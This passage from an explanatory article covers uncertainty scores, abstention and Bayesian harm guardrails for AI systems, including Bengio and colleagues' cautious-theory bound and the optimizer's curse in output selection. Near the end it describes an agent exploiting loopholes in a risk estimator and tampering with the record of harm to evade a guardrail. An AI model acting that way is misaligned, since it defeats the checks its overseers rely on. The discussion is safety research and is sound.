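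Rabanser and Papernot also state a theorem bounding the gap by the sum of one term for each cause. The bound as printed can fail. Suppose the outcome is 1 with probability 0.3 at every input, and a classifier always predicts 1 but answers only 30% of the inputs. The ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 30%, so the gap is 0.7. By the paper's definitions, the noise term is 0.3 and the terms for model simplicity and ordering are both zero. The bound would hold in this example if the model-simplicity term were defined as the accuracy lost compared with the best classifier, which is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The list of causes is still a useful guide to what to investigate, but the formula doesn't reliably bound the gap.

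The third cause explains why recalibration often fails to help. If a correction lowers every confidence score but keeps their order, a system that answers the 80% of inputs with the highest scores will answer the same ones as before. Calibration matters more under Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for abstaining, where a score of 75% that should be 60% can lead the system to answer when it should abstain.

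Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number, can change the order of the inputs when there are three or more classes, but rarely by much. In tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, it improved calibration and left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging changed the order. Simplifying scores, as histogram binning does, can do harm because many inputs get the same score and the choice among them is then effectively random.

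The gap also widened when the data changed, both as artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images became more severe and when a cancer detector received tissue images from a different hospital system. Abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones, so the classifier made more confident errors.

Rabanser and Papernot got similar results in a small test on language models. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and used the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. The gap, averaged over all values of c, was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The researchers chose these quarters by how well people and language models agreed, so some of the "noisy" questions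 may just have been hard.

### Using a cautious theory instead of the average

Both abstention rules average over the posterior, and an average can hide a theory that predicts a disaster. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail, which is a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks the ones that are too dangerous. The guardrail has a posterior over theories of how the world works, and each theory gives a probability that the action causes harm. Suppose there are three theories:

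| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The products add up to an average harm probability of about 0.055, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would allow the action. That is the right probability for a single action if the posterior is right. But if the second theory is true, half of all such actions cause harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, whichever it is.

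Their first theorem covers independent observations from a fixed source. It assumes a countable set of distinct theories that includes the true one with a prior probability above zero. The guardrail picks a cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. The theorem guarantees that, after some finite number of observations, the harm probability under the cautious theory is always at least as high as under the true one. In the example, the second theory is the cautious one, so the bound is 0.5 and the guardrail blocks the action.

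The proof relies on the true theory eventually having the highest posterior. Write P\* and h\* for its posterior and harm probability, and P and h for those of the cautious theory. From then on,

P\* · h ≥ P · h ≥ P\* · h\*

The first step holds because P\* is the largest posterior, and the second because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by P\* gives h ≥ h\*. However, the theorem does not specify how many observations it takes for the true theory to become the most probable. If the third theory in the example is true, its harm probability of 0.9 exceeds the bound, because the data have not yet made it the most probable theory.

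An AI system's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are usually not independent. Bengio and colleagues handle such data using the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

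The guardrail can then keep every theory that might still be true. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If

α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every step. The highest harm probability in the set is therefore a valid bound at every step and for every action.

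In the example, the second theory's fraction is 0.09/0.99, or 0.091, and the third's is 0.01. The bound is 0.9 if α is below 0.01, 0.5 if α is between 0.01 and 0.091, and 0.001 if α is higher. If each theory has a prior of one third, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.0167, so a value of 0.015 gives a bound of 0.5. A 99% guarantee requires α below 0.0033, which raises the bound to 0.9. With thousands of theories, each prior would be much smaller, so α would be too, and the guardrail would have to account for some very improbable theories.

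Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated game with 1,024 theories about the rewards. In each round, a player chooses one of ten actions and receives a noisy reward, but a reward above a set limit causes an explosion that ends the game. With a very low α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the player earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the first theorem was also very conservative, although the data were not independent.

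The game also shows how small risks add up. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit on the probability of harm was 0.1 per action. Over 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%.

### If the true theory is missing

Both guarantees depend on realizability, the condition that the true theory is among those the guardrail considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a short critique submitted to the forum LessWrong, argues that checking this condition is as hard as the original safety problem. A developer who could verify that the set of theories contained a correct theory of everything relevant to harm would already have most of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The critique also objects that the proofs require the set to be countable.

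Bengio and colleagues state both conditions and give an example of what can go wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories considered are that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. The log-odds between the theories then follow a random walk, so the posterior probability of each theory comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. If only one of the theories predicts that an action is harmful, the guardrail could keep switching between blocking and allowing it.

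Countability is easier to satisfy than realizability. A computer can represent only finitely many settings of a model, but the truth is unlikely to match any of them exactly. If the guardrail used a continuous range instead, such as every possible slope of a line, each value would have a prior probability of zero, and no positive α would meet the theorem's condition. For independent data, the posterior may still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, but a theory that predicts ordinary observations well can be wrong about harm.

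A learned approximation to the posterior can also miss theories. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio considers this more dangerous than including false theories, which mostly makes the system too cautious. If the approximation in the example missed both the second and third theories, the bound would fall to 0.001. Sampling from the approximation would not reveal the problem, because it would almost never produce the missing theories. Bengio suggests searching more widely for hypotheses and making sure the system considers published ones.

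*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines safety relative to the posterior rather than the truth. The proposed system withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, and it does not establish whether the data are sufficient for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers.

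### When a search selects the outputs

Error estimates become less reliable when a system generates many candidate outputs and keeps the one with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose every candidate has a true risk of 0.2, and the estimator's errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The estimate for a randomly chosen candidate is 0.2 on average, but the lowest estimate is below 0.2 on average, so the system tends to underestimate the risk of the output it keeps.

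| Candidates | Average estimate for the safest-looking one | Chance that at least one scores below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 74% |

With a thousand candidates, a filter that accepts any with an estimated risk below 0.05 would usually accept at least one, even though every candidate's true risk is 0.20. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse.

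Rare blind spots are worse. Suppose the estimator is exactly right for 999 outputs in 1,000 but estimates a risk of 0.01 for the remaining one, whose true risk is 0.9. Its average error on random outputs is less than 0.001, so an ordinary test would probably miss the problem. But if safe-looking outputs are otherwise rare, a search for the safest-looking of 5,000 candidates has a 99% chance of selecting a blind spot.

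An exact posterior with the right prior does not have this problem on average. Its estimate for each candidate already takes account of all the data, so choosing a candidate by its estimate adds no new information. In the table's example, a learner who knew that all candidates were equally risky would estimate 0.2 for each of them and ignore the differences in score. Approximate posteriors, ensembles, error predictors and exact posteriors with the wrong prior can all have the problem. For example, the relevance vector machine described earlier is most certain far from its data, so a search for confident predictions would select points there.

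Observing the outcome of each selected candidate helps correct these errors. When DEUP searched for the maximum of a function, it measured the function at every point it chose and then updated its error predictor. A system that gets no feedback on its chosen answers can't make this correction. A second estimator can also help if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the table's example, it would give the selected candidate an average score of 0.2. It would not help if both estimators were wrong about the same candidates in the same way.

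The problem is harder if the system that proposes outputs can learn from the filter's decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe preventing an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator as an open problem. They also consider an agent that could tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs, and another predicts only whether the system records it. The two agree as long as the recording works, so the data cannot distinguish them. A guardrail with a low enough α would probably keep both theories, and could block a first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm. A guardrail that used the posterior average could give that theory too little weight to block the attempt.

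### Checks before relying on a score

A user can make several checks before relying on an uncertainty score:

1. Write down the costs of a wrong answer, of abstaining and of asking someone else. If the choice is between answering and abstaining, the score should estimate total loss. If a better-informed source is available, it should estimate regret.
2. Compare the score with actual losses on examples that played no part in training either the model or the score. A system that answers a fixed share of inputs needs the right order, while one with a fixed threshold also needs calibration.
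3. Count the test examples that the system accepted. If 100 accepted answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.
4. Get two independent answers for a sample of inputs with high scores, to estimate how much of the model's error there is noise.
5. Test the score on data that differ from the training data in the way that future inputs probably will, such as records from another hospital or a later year. If errors rise there but the scores do not, low scores are no reason to trust the model on such inputs.
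6. If the system selects among candidates, test the outputs it selects, using as many candidates as it will in practice. Results on random outputs can miss the blind spots that a search would find.
7. Compare how often the system abstains for different groups of people, and what happens to them afterwards. Rabanser and Papernot warn that abstention can fall more heavily on some groups, and that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it does not want to serve.
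8. Repeat the tests whenever someone retrains the model.
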